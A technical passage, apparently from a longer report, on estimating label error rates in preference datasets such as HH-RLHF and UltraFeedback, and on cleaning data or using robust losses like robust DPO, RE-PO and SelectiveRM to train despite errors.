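To confirm a suspicion, someone has to read separate samples of the current model's passes and fails, looking for wrong responses that the checker accepted and correct ones that it rejected. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates at the start and end of training, because the checker may be wrong more or less often once the model's responses have changed.

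## Estimating the error rate without trusted labels

Every audit described so far needs people to vote on a sample of pairs. Two kinds of method estimate an error rate without those votes. One compares several labellers with each other, and the other compares the labels with the predictions of a model trained on them. Both rely on an assumption about how errors arise. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate can look normal but be far off.

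### Accuracy from pairwise agreement

Suppose two labellers with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ label the same shuffled pairs. If their errors are independent once the true label is given, their agreement rate $g_{12}$ satisfies

$$2g_{12} - 1 = (2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1)$$

The quantity $c_i = 2a_i - 1$ measures how far a labeller is above chance. It is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect labeller. One agreement rate gives only the product of $c_1$ and $c_2$, which is why the ceiling formula for human votes had to assume that everyone is equally accurate. A third labeller makes that assumption unnecessary, because three agreement rates determine three accuracies:

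$$c_1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2g_{12}-1)(2g_{13}-1)}{2g_{23}-1}}$$

Suppose the first and second labellers agree on 62% of pairs, the first and third on 56%, and the second and third on 54%. The three products are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. The formula gives $c_1 = \sqrt{0.24 \times 0.12 / 0.08} = 0.6$, an accuracy of 80%. The same calculation, which doesn't require anyone to read the responses, gives 70% for the second labeller and 60% for the third.

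Accuracies of 20%, 30% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates as 80%, 70% and 60%, so the auditor has to assume that the labellers are mostly better than chance. The method also needs a lot of data, though this matters little for rules that can label a whole dataset for free. For the 80% labeller, the 95% margin of error is about ±4 points with 10,000 pairs and ±1.3 with 100,000, while people checking 500 pairs directly would get ±3.5.

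It matters more for rules that often abstain, because the formula can only use pairs that both rules label. On HH-RLHF, the rule against offensive words (1.3% coverage) and the rule that counts numbers (7%) would both label only about 150 of the 169,000 pairs if their coverage were independent.

### What shared errors do to the estimate

Now suppose the first two labellers tend to make the same mistakes. Their accuracies are still 80% and 70%, but they are both wrong on the same 11% of pairs, instead of the 6% expected if their errors were independent. Their agreement rises from 62% to 72%, and nothing else changes.

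| Labeller | True accuracy | Estimate, independent errors | Estimate, first two share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 80% | 91% |
| Second | 70% | 70% | 77% |
| Third | 60% | 60% | 57% |

The estimated error rates are too low for the two labellers with shared errors and too high for the independent one. Torrance (1994) describes the same pattern among observers in medical testing.

A fourth labeller makes it possible to test for shared errors. Suppose its accuracy is 65% and its errors are independent. Three trios now give an estimate of the first labeller's accuracy. The two that include the second labeller give 91%, and the one without it gives 80%. A mismatch this large means that some errors are shared. Taking the majority estimate would be a mistake here, because the two trios that agree are both wrong. But if the auditor repeats the calculation for every labeller, all the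 odd results come from trios that contain both the first and the second, which shows that these two share errors.

The test fails if all the labellers share a bias. Suppose several text rules are each right on 53% of pairs, but any two of them agree on 60% because they all partly measure length. Every trio of rules then gives each rule an estimated accuracy of 72%. These estimates are consistent with each other but 19 points too high, because the formula measures how well each rule tracks whatever the rules have in common, which in this case isn't quality.

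Estimates based on agreement are especially vulnerable to correlated errors when the rules barely beat chance. Two rules with accuracies of 52% to 54%, typical of the text rules on HH-RLHF, would agree on 50.1% to 50.3% of pairs if their errors were independent. Even a slight overlap in what the rules measure therefore affects their agreement far more than their accuracy does.

### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

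The trio formula assumes two equally common labels and one accuracy per labeller. A more general method is much older than language models. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for patient records, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true answer is unknown. It allows any number of labels and gives each labeller a separate error rate for every combination of true and recorded label. It works as follows:

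1. Guess the true label of each item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct. Compute how common each true label is, and how often each labeller gives label $c$ to items whose true label is $l$.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each true label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. From the second round on, an item with a 70% probability of label A counts as 0.7 of an A and 0.3 of a B.

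Step 3 is Bayes' rule. If $w_l$ is the share of items with true label $l$, $z_{ij}$ is the label that labeller $i$ gave item $j$, and $\mu_i(c \mid l)$ is the rate from step 2, then

$$q_j(l) \propto w_l \prod_i \mu_i(z_{ij} \mid l)$$

where $q_j(l)$ is the probability that item $j$ has true label $l$. Multiplying the rates together is only valid if the labellers' errors are independent given the true label, so this method needs the same assumption as the trio formula. For shuffled pairs with one accuracy per labeller, step 3 reduces to the log-odds vote used for combining text rules.

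The three labellers from the first example agree with the majority vote on 82%, 80% and 74% of pairs, so those are their estimated accuracies after the first round. All three estimates are too high because each labeller's own vote counts towards the majority it is compared with. The second round gives 78%, 75% and 67%, and the sixth gives 77%, 72% and 61%. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", and it takes many more rounds for the estimates to reach 80%, 70% and 60%.

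Stopping after the first round is the same as scoring labellers against the majority vote, which people often do. Scoring them against the best labeller is no better. If the auditor treated the first labeller's choices as the truth, the second would appear to be 62% accurate instead of 70%. Walter and Irwig warn against this in medicine, where people may be tempted to assume that a senior clinician is always right.

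The procedure can also settle on a solution that isn't the best, depending on the initial guess. To avoid this, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, split the labellers into three groups and calculate the starting rates from how the groups' labels occur together. They prove that the estimates are then close to the best possible if the average labeller in each group is more likely to give the right label than any particular wrong one.

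These methods don't help if labellers' errors aren't independent. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this independence model a simplification of reality that has nevertheless been very useful. The simplification is large for preference pairs because some pairs are much harder than others, so labellers with nothing else in common will still tend to fail on the same pairs.

### Snorkel's label model and Weaver

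Snorkel's label model estimates the accuracies of all the rules together. It looks for the set of accuracies that best reproduces how often the rules agree. For shuffled pairs without abstentions, this means choosing the $c_i$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i<j} \big[(2g_{ij} - 1) - c_i c_j\big]^2$$

Ten rules have 45 pairwise agreement rates, and ten accuracies usually can't fit them all exactly. If the misfit is concentrated in one pair of rules, those two probably share errors. This extends the fourth-labeller test to a large set of rules and, like that test, can't detect a bias that all of them share. An undetected shared bias may be why Snorkel was so overconfident about its HH-RLHF labels.

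Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, used this kind of estimation to combine imperfect checkers. Their system, Weaver, tries to pick a correct response out of 100 that Llama 3.3 70B wrote for the same question. It combines the verdicts of 33 reward models and LLM judges. On four benchmarks with known answers, it chose a correct response far more often than simpler methods:

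| How the response is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First response | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Highest average score from ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A correct response whenever there is one | 91.9% |

Single responses are harder to handle than shuffled pairs. The share of correct responses, $\pi$, isn't one half, and each checker has two error rates instead of one. The probability that checkers $i$ and $j$ both accept a response is

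$$\pi\, t_i t_j + (1-\pi)\, f_i f_j$$

where $t$ is the share of correct responses that a checker accepts and $f$ is its false positive rate. Weaver fits these rates to the observed verdicts but takes $\pi$ from a labelled sample of about 1% of the questions. That is only five to ten questions, but with 100 responses each it comes to 500 to 1,000 known labels.

The labelled questions also set the cut-offs that turn reward scores into yes-or-no votes. Weaver averaged 87.5% when 5% of the questions had labels, and 79.0% with a fixed cut-off instead. Its performance with 1% labelled is less clear, because the paper reports 84.5% in one table and 87.5% in another.

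Removing poor checkers made a similar difference. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues dropped those that accepted almost everything or almost nothing, the average rose from 79.4% to 85.2%, and the figure for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 52.0% to 72.7%. They had already excluded reward models that did no better than chance on the benchmarks' training questions, a step that also requires known answers.

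Weaver still needs a few labels. Its results also don't show that the estimated error rates were accurate, since a system can pick the right response with the wrong weights. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding checkers helped less and less, which they attributed to shared biases on hard questions, where the independence assumption is weakest.

### When each pair has only one label

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so there is no second labeller to compare it with. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the model they are training as the second opinion. If the model gives a probability $p$ that the chosen response really is better, and the annotator is right with probability $\eta$, the probability that the label is correct is

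$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

For an annotator who is right 80% of the time, a label to which the model assigns $p = 0.9$ is 97% likely to be correct, and one with $p = 0.1$ is 31% likely. The annotator's new $\eta$ is the average of $w$ over all their labels, and the two calculations alternate as in Dawid and Skene's algorithm. RE-PO also uses $w$ to weight the labels in training.

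Cao and colleagues prove that this method recovers each annotator's true reliability if the model's probabilities perfectly match the true preferences. That is a demanding condition for a model still being trained on the same labels. If the model knows nothing and $p$ is always 0.5, then $w = \eta$, and the estimate stays at its starting value. An auditor can check for this by running the method from two starting values, such as 0.6 and 0.9. If the results differ, the data doesn't determine the estimate.

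### Confident learning

In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) also compare labels with a model's predictions, but their method doesn't require knowing who gave each label. Their open-source package, Cleanlab, makes it easy to run on almost any labelled dataset.

The first step is to get predictions for items the model hasn't trained on, because a model can memorise wrong labels in its training data. Northcutt and colleagues split the data into four parts, train on three, predict the labels of the fourth, and rotate until every item has a prediction.

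The second step sets a threshold for each class. The threshold $t_j$ is the average probability that the model gives to class $j$ among items labelled $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{x \text{ labelled } j} \hat p_j(x)$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of items labelled $j$ and $\hat p_j(x)$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. If the model is overconfident about one class, the threshold for that class goes up too.

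The third step counts how many items with each observed label appear to belong to each class. An item counts towards class $j$ if its probability for $j$ reaches $t_j$. An item that reaches the thresholds for several classes counts towards the most probable of them, and an item that reaches none is left out.

Suppose 600 responses have the label "good" and 400 have the label "bad", with thresholds of 0.8 for good and 0.7 for bad. A response labelled good to which the model gives a 75% probability of being bad counts as an error. One with a 60% probability of being bad doesn't count at all, because it reaches neither threshold. The counts might look like this:

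| Observed label | Inferred good | Inferred bad | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (600) | 360 | 40 | 200 |
| Bad (400) | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The method then scales each row up to its full size, as if the omitted responses had the same error rate as the counted ones. The good row becomes 540 and 60, and the bad row becomes 60 and 340. The estimated error rate is therefore 120 in 1,000, or 12%, although only 70 responses appear in the table as mislabelled. Anyone quoting a figure from confident learning should specify whether it is the scaled estimate or the number of responses identified as mislabelled.

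Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones under certain conditions, mainly that the chance of an error depends only on an item's true class and that the model's mistakes are never large enough to push a probability across a threshold. In their main tests, they flipped labels of photographs at random according to class, so the first condition held by design. That condition usually fails in preference data, because the chance of an error also depends on the pair being compared.

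Even on photographs, the errors the method finds can differ from the ones people see. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports such a mismatch on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In ImageNet, a much larger collection, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 images of missiles were mislabeled "projectile". Because a missile is a projectile, the fault lies in the overlapping classes, and an annotator who chose "projectile" hasn't misread the picture.

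### The 2026 estimates for preference datasets

In May 2026, Pan and colleagues published Cleanlab estimates for five well-known datasets in their paper on optimal transport:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Items | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.1% |
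| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.8% |

The paper's appendix doesn't show that the human labels in HH-RLHF and SHP, which draws on votes for Reddit comments, are close to worthless, or that GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback are mostly right.

#### What Cleanlab flagged

The items are single responses, not pairs. For three of the datasets, Pan and colleagues split the responses into two classes by score, using helpfulness from 0 to 4 in HelpSteer, GPT-4's overall rating in UltraFeedback, and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. The appendix puts the cut-off at the median, although the main text says the mean. A flagged response is therefore one that appears to be on the wrong side of the cut-off. If a helpfulness score of 3 falls below the cut-off and 4 falls above it, an annotator who is one point stricter than average can produce a "wrong"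 label without making a mistake. A response can also be on the correct side of the cut-off and still lose a comparison it should have won.

Pan and colleagues don't describe in the appendix how they labelled HH-RLHF and SHP, which record choices rather than scores. But 321,600 is exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF's training set, so they probably counted every chosen response as good and every rejected one as bad. This would produce false alarms even in flawless data, because a chosen response is only known to be better than the alternative.

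Confident learning can estimate an error rate of 17% even when every label is right. Suppose every pair is in the right order, the two responses in a pair are drawn independently from the whole range of quality, and the model estimates each response's quality exactly. A response at the 30th percentile then has a 30% chance of being the chosen one, and both thresholds are two thirds. One in nine chosen responses is in the bottom third, chosen only because the other response was even worse, and one in nine rejected responses is in the top third. Confident learning flags all of these as errors, which is 11% of the responses, and after scaling up it estimates the error rate at 17%.

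The appendix has only one sentence on Cleanlab. It doesn't identify the model that supplied the probabilities or give that model's accuracy. Pan and colleagues don't show any flagged items or report that a person checked them.

#### A weak model looks like noisy labels

The missing information about the model is a serious gap, because a poor model and poor labels can both produce a high error estimate in confident learning. If a model has learned nothing, its probabilities vary at random around one value, so about half of the items cross the threshold for the wrong class. Even if every label is correct, the estimated error rate is then close to 50%, which is close to SHP's 48%.

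As with two labellers, a single agreement rate between a model and the labels doesn't show how often each is wrong. If a model matches 61% of the labels, the model could be perfect and 39% of the labels wrong, or the labels could be perfect and the model 61% accurate. The thresholds correct for overconfidence in one class, but they don't separate model error from label error. A third labeller would make this possible if its errors were independent of the other two. An LLM judge from an unrelated model family is one candidate, though it may well share a preference for length.

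Two earlier results suggest that 39% is too high for HH-RLHF, at least as a rate of random errors. If each annotator independently made mistakes on 39% of pairs, two of them would agree on only 52%, but they agree on about 63%. A model could also match at most 61% of such labels, but the reward models in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* matched 76% of held-out human choices on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness. Random errors can therefore affect at most 24% of those helpfulness labels and 28% of the harmlessness labels. Reward model accuracy is a useful check on any noise estimate because measuring it takes only one reward model and some held-out labels. It doesn't limit the rate of systematic errors, which a model can learn to predict.

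When two responses are about equally good, it is hard to predict from their quality which one an annotator chose, so the model will often favour the one the annotator rejected. A method that classes every label as either right or wrong then counts a matter of taste as an error. Cao and colleagues similarly don't separate errors from matters of taste when they cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of preference pairs may be "corrupted or inconsistent".

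#### Low estimates can hide systematic errors

Confident learning finds almost no errors in labels produced by a length rule, even if the rule is wrong on 40% of pairs. Held-out predictions don't help, because the held-out labels follow the same rule.

UltraFeedback's 6.1% could therefore mean that GPT-4 is usually right or only that it is predictable. Argilla found enough inconsistencies in the overall scores to rebuild the labels, which is a reason to doubt that GPT-4 is usually right. HelpSteer's 3.6% also looks low compared with its successor, HelpSteer2, where annotators disagreed about which response was better on 24% of pairs.

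Pan and colleagues nevertheless cite the low figures to justify treating HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF as reliable ground truth in their experiments. The estimates also affect training, because their method, SelectiveRM, leaves out a share of the data equal to the estimated error rate, which would be 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF.

#### Testing the assumptions without human labels

An auditor can measure how much an estimated error rate depends on the model by repeating the estimate with a stronger one. The dataset's true error rate doesn't change with the model, so if a larger reward model lowers the estimate from 39% to 25%, at least 14 points of the first figure came from the weaker model. The auditor can also shuffle all the labels and run the method again to see what estimate it produces when there is nothing to learn.

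To test whether errors depend only on the class, the auditor can compare the flagged share across prompt topics, response lengths and differences in length between the two responses. If that share is 10% where one response is much longer and 45% where the lengths are similar, a single error rate doesn't describe the data. The labels may be worse on the second group, or the model may have learned little besides length, and someone has to read the pairs to find out which.

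### What a few hundred human labels add

In the example with three labellers, 200 pairs with trusted labels are enough to reveal the shared errors. The agreement formula gives an accuracy of 91% for the first labeller, but the trusted sample would give about 80%, with a margin of error of 5.5 points.

The auditor can use the same sample to test whether the labellers' errors are independent, by comparing the second labeller's error rate on pairs the first labeller got right with its rate on pairs the first got wrong. If the errors were independent, the rate would be 30% in both groups. In the example it is 24% where the first labeller is right and 55% where it is wrong, a difference too large to attribute to chance even though the second group has only about 40 pairs. This test can detect a bias that all the labellers share, which no comparison among the labellers can.

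For confident learning, the auditor should sample flagged and unflagged pairs separately. Checking only the flagged pairs shows how many are false alarms but misses the systematic errors, most of which go unflagged because the model has learned them. The annotators should see both responses, even if the method scored them one at a time, but not which pairs were flagged. They also need a way to record that neither response is clearly better.

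Suppose a method flags 39% of the pairs in a dataset, and trusted annotators examine 200 flagged and 200 unflagged pairs:

| | Label wrong | No clear winner | Label right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (39% of pairs) | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Unflagged (61% of pairs) | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| All pairs, weighted | 18% | 28% | 54% |

The error rate is then 18%, with a margin of about 3.5 points, less than half the rate the flags suggested. Another 28% of pairs have no clear winner. The method didn't flag about a third of the wrong labels. A flagged label is three times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, but deleting every flagged pair would remove as many correct labels as wrong ones.

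## Cleaning labels and training despite errors

A developer who suspects that some labels are wrong can remove or correct them before training, or keep them and change the loss to reduce their effect. Cleaning has worked better on real preference datasets, although most of that evidence comes from models' scores. Changing the loss works well when labels are flipped at random, but it can make training worse when the errors correlate with a feature such as length.

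### Thirteen ways to clean a dataset

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 cleaning methods on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. Its benchmark, PrefCleanBench, trains Llama 3 8B to imitate the chosen responses and then applies DPO, once with the original data and once with each cleaned version.

Ten of the methods pair one of five detectors with one of two treatments, which are removing the flagged pairs and flipping their labels. The detectors flag a pair as follows:

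- LLM judge: GPT-4o gives the rejected response a higher score than the chosen one.
- Reward gap: eight reward models, trained on the same dataset with different random seeds, score both responses. The detector flags the 10% to 40% of pairs where the chosen response has the smallest average lead.
- Unanimous committee: six public reward models all prefer the rejected response.
- Majority committee: at least four of the same six prefer it.
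- Difficulty gap: a language model measures how much the prompt helps it predict each response. The detector flags the pairs where the prompt helps most with the chosen response compared with the rejected one.

A reward model outside the committee then scored the trained models' responses. Each cell below gives two average scores, the first after removing the flagged pairs and the second after flipping them.

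| Detector | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original data) | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| LLM judge | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Reward gap | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| Unanimous committee | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
| Majority committee | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
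| Difficulty gap | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |

Removing the pairs that a majority of the committee rejected gave the highest score on all four datasets. Flipping labels did worse than removing pairs in 16 of 20 comparisons, and worse than leaving the data unchanged in 17 of 20.

#### Why flipping does worse

Flipping flagged labels reduces the number of errors only if more than half of them are wrong. Removing them lowers the error rate whenever they are wrong more often than the rest. In the earlier audit example, half of the flagged labels were wrong, so flipping them all would create as many errors as it corrected. Removing them would cut the share of wrong labels from 18% to 10%.

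Many bad pairs also have problems that no label can fix. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee majority had rejected and 50 that it had kept. Many of the rejected pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no product data. The responses to these prompts were usually generic or made up, so neither deserved to be chosen. *PLC-DPO* (2026) offers a third treatment, which keeps such pairs but treats them as having no preferred direction.

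Yeh and Li also looked at HH-RLHF pairs on which GPT-4o and the committee disagreed. These were mostly pairs of similar quality, including some where both responses were harmful. They suggest that GPT-4o keeps about half of these pairs by chance, while the committee's mixed votes make removal more likely. But if each of the committee's six votes were a coin toss, at least four would go against the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than GPT-4o. The committee's advantage probably comes from something else, such as the data its members learned from.

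This outside data matters for programmatic labels because reward models trained on a length rule's labels can't be used to find the rule's errors, for the same reason that confident learning can't. Public reward models were not trained on those labels, although they can still share the rule's bias.

#### How much to remove

Yeh and Li report that removing 20% to 30% of pairs works best, but this depends on the dataset. On UltraFeedback, removing pairs with the reward-gap detector lowered the score at every setting, from 4.11 for the original data to 3.99 with 10% removed and 3.73 with 40% removed. The table also favors the reward-gap and difficulty-gap detectors because it shows each at the share that scored best.

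The majority committee doesn't need a preset share. It raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training method, covering DPO and seven alternatives. Its gains were less consistent across base models. With five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the reward rose in every case on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only five of ten cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

#### How far to trust the scores

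In the best-performing method, a committee of reward models chose which pairs to remove, and a reward model outside the committee scored the results. This prevents direct circularity, but the models may still share biases because public reward models often learn from overlapping data. If they all score a certain style higher, removing pairs labeled against that style will raise the evaluation score whether or not those labels were wrong.

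The second measure was the win-tie rate, the share of 200 prompts on which GPT-4o judged the model trained on cleaned data at least as good as the model trained on the original data. Almost every method scored above 50%, but because ties count, the break-even point is higher. Two equally good models that tie on 30% of prompts would each score 65%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, flipping the pairs flagged by the committee majority scored 55%, while the average reward fell by half. Yeh and Li report high agreement between GPT-4o and people who compared responses to 50 HH-RLHF prompts.

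The PKU-SafeRLHF scores are also strangely uneven. Removing the pairs that all six reward models rejected lowered the score from 6.32 to 3.27, but also removing the pairs that four or five models rejected raised it to 8.48. Label quality alone seems unlikely to cause this, so training results may be much less stable than the table suggests.

A gain after cleaning doesn't prove that the removed labels were wrong either. The other three methods select data by the prompt or the chosen response alone, without looking for wrong labels. One of them, which keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most semantic tags, still raised the score to 6.72 on HH-RLHF and 7.03 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without verified labels they can't measure how many errors a method misses or how many correct labels it removes.

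### The robust DPO loss

A developer can correct for the average effect of wrong labels without identifying which ones are wrong. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derive a loss that does this when every label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped.

Write $\ell(w,l)$ for the DPO loss when $w$ is the chosen response and $l$ the rejected one, and suppose $w$ really is better. The pair appears in the data as $(w,l)$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and as $(l,w)$ with probability $\varepsilon$. The aim is to find numbers $a$ and $b$ such that $a$ times the loss in the observed order, plus $b$ times the loss in the reverse order, equals $\ell(w,l)$ on average. This requires

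$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon\, b = 1, \qquad \varepsilon\, a + (1-\varepsilon)\,b = 0$$

The first equation makes the coefficient of $\ell(w,l)$ equal to 1, and the second removes $\ell(l,w)$. The solution is $a = (1-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and $b = -\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which gives the robust loss

$$\hat\ell(w,l) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\ell(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

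Suppose 20% of labels flip, and the model favours the better response by a reward gap of 2. The DPO loss is 0.127 for the correct label and 2.127 for the flipped one. The robust loss is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.127 - 0.2 \times 2.127}{0.6} = -0.54 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.8 \times 2.127 - 0.2 \times 0.127}{0.6} = 2.79$$

The average is $0.8 \times (-0.54) + 0.2 \times 2.79 = 0.13$, the same as with a clean label. Plain DPO would average 0.53.

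Label smoothing is an older remedy that looks similar but has a plus sign where the robust loss has a minus, and no divisor:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(w,l) + \varepsilon\,\ell(l,w)$$

It treats every label as only $1-\varepsilon$ certain, which keeps the model from becoming too confident in any of them. Both losses change how strongly a label pushes the model. Robust DPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the weight of every pair in the gradient, while label smoothing subtracts $\varepsilon$. For the same pair, the weights are:

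| Loss | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a flipped label | Average push towards the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no flips | 0.12 | – | +0.12 |
| DPO, 20% flips | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| Label smoothing, 20% flips | −0.08 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| Robust DPO, 20% flips | 0.45 | 1.21 | +0.12 |

When the average push is negative, training shrinks the gap. Plain DPO shrinks it until the model gives the better response an 80% chance of winning, and label smoothing shrinks it until that chance is 68%. Neither ranks the worse response higher, which is why ordinary training tolerates random label flips. Robust DPO pushes as hard on average as it would with clean labels, but each label, including the wrong ones, moves the model further in its own direction.

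The robust loss has no lower limit, because the subtracted term keeps growing as the model becomes surer of a label. A large model that sees the same pairs repeatedly and memorises the flipped labels can therefore keep lowering its loss on them.

#### Results with injected and natural errors

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the robust DPO loss on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, flipped 40% of the labels at random, and trained GPT-2 Large. The average reward was 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with plain DPO and 0.83 with label smoothing. Plain DPO on unflipped labels also reached 0.99. Label smoothing helped when they trained a separate reward model first, raising the final reward from 0.78 to 0.87, but the robust version of that method reached 0.94.

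Robust DPO also beat plain DPO in their dialogue experiment, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1. It raised Llama 2 7B's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for plain DPO and 39% for label smoothing.

In later comparisons on datasets with natural errors, robust DPO did worse than plain DPO. In PrefCleanBench, it scored lower on all four datasets when both were trained on the original data, for example 4.24 against 6.00 on HH-RLHF. Even when trained on data the committee had cleaned, robust DPO scored below plain DPO trained on the original data. On AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, Cao and colleagues found robust DPO 0.4 points behind plain DPO with Mistral 7B and 3.5 points behind with Llama 3 8B. Poor tuning could explain some of this. Another likely reason is that natural errors aren't random flips with one known rate.

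#### The cost in labels

The divisor $1-2\varepsilon$ shows how much information the labels still contain. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels to get the same guarantee that plain DPO has with clean data:

| Label accuracy | Divisor | Labels needed per clean label |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 6.3 |
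| 60% | 0.20 | 25 |
| 53% | 0.06 | about 280 |

The text rules labeled about 53% of HH-RLHF pairs correctly. Their errors aren't random, but even if they were, labels on all 169,000 pairs would be about as useful as 600 clean labels, which a vendor or a small team can produce by hand.

The correction also becomes very sensitive to $\varepsilon$ at this level. If someone checks 500 pairs and finds 53% accuracy, the margin of error is 4.4 points, so the true figure could be 50%. At 50%, the divisor is zero and the loss is undefined. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues choose $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation, which requires validation labels that are clean or have errors of a known kind.

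### Reweighting and selective matching

Robust DPO treats every label as equally likely to be wrong, whereas RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, estimates the probability $w$ that each label is correct. During training, it gives the recorded label weight $w$ and the reversed label weight $1-w$. A label with $w = 0.97$ has almost its normal effect, and one with $w = 0.31$ pushes the model mostly in the opposite direction.

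Cao and colleagues added RE-PO to DPO and three other losses, and trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose in all eight combinations of loss and model, by 1.3 to 7.0 points. Label smoothing raised the win rate in only four of the eight, though it beat RE-PO in two.

The largest gain, from 28.5% to 35.5% with DPO on Mistral, depends on two settings. The 35.5% result came from a starting reliability of 0.9, while starting values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave about 31%. Changing how quickly the reliability estimate updates also lowered the result, to between 30.1% and 33.4%. A developer who can't tune these settings on trusted data should expect a gain nearer two or three points.

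The UltraFeedback pairs don't distinguish between annotators, so RE-PO had to estimate a single reliability for all the labels. On MultiPref, which identifies each of its 227 annotators, RE-PO raised the win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. The same approach could estimate a separate reliability for each labelling rule.

SelectiveRM, from Pan and colleagues, leaves doubtful labels out while it trains a reward model on single responses. It compares every labelled response $i$ with the model's prediction for every response $j$ and gives the match a cost:

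$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 + \text{loss}(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

Here $z$ is a numerical representation of the text's meaning, $r_i$ is the label and $\hat r_j$ is the predicted score. A match has a low penalty if the two responses are similar and the label fits the prediction. An algorithm finds the set of matches with the lowest total penalty that covers only part of the data, ideally a share equal to one minus the error rate. If a response is labelled "bad" but the model gives similar responses high scores, all its matches have high penalties, so the algorithm tends to leave it out of the training step.

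Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three datasets and measured each reward model's squared error against the unflipped test labels:

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Best of the 15 other noise-reducing methods | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM without similarity | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

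The method improves on ordinary training by 11% to 36%, but only slightly on the best existing method. The version that ignores similarity between texts does nearly as well, so most of the benefit comes from leaving labels out.

Pan and colleagues also used the reward models in reinforcement learning. With Qwen2.5 7B, safety scores rose by 1.8 points on HarmBench, 5.1 on FFT and 2.6 on DAN, three tests of harmful behaviour, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Their method assumes that correct labels are more consistent across similar responses than wrong ones, so they note that it may fail when the errors form a systematic pattern, a weakness that matters for programmatic labels.

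### What injected errors do to a model

To measure the damage from label errors, researchers start with labels they trust and flip a known share. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) at Google published the earliest detailed study for language models, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters and treated its judgements as the truth. They then used DPO to train a much smaller model to summarise posts and answer users, and measured how often its responses beat those of the starting model.

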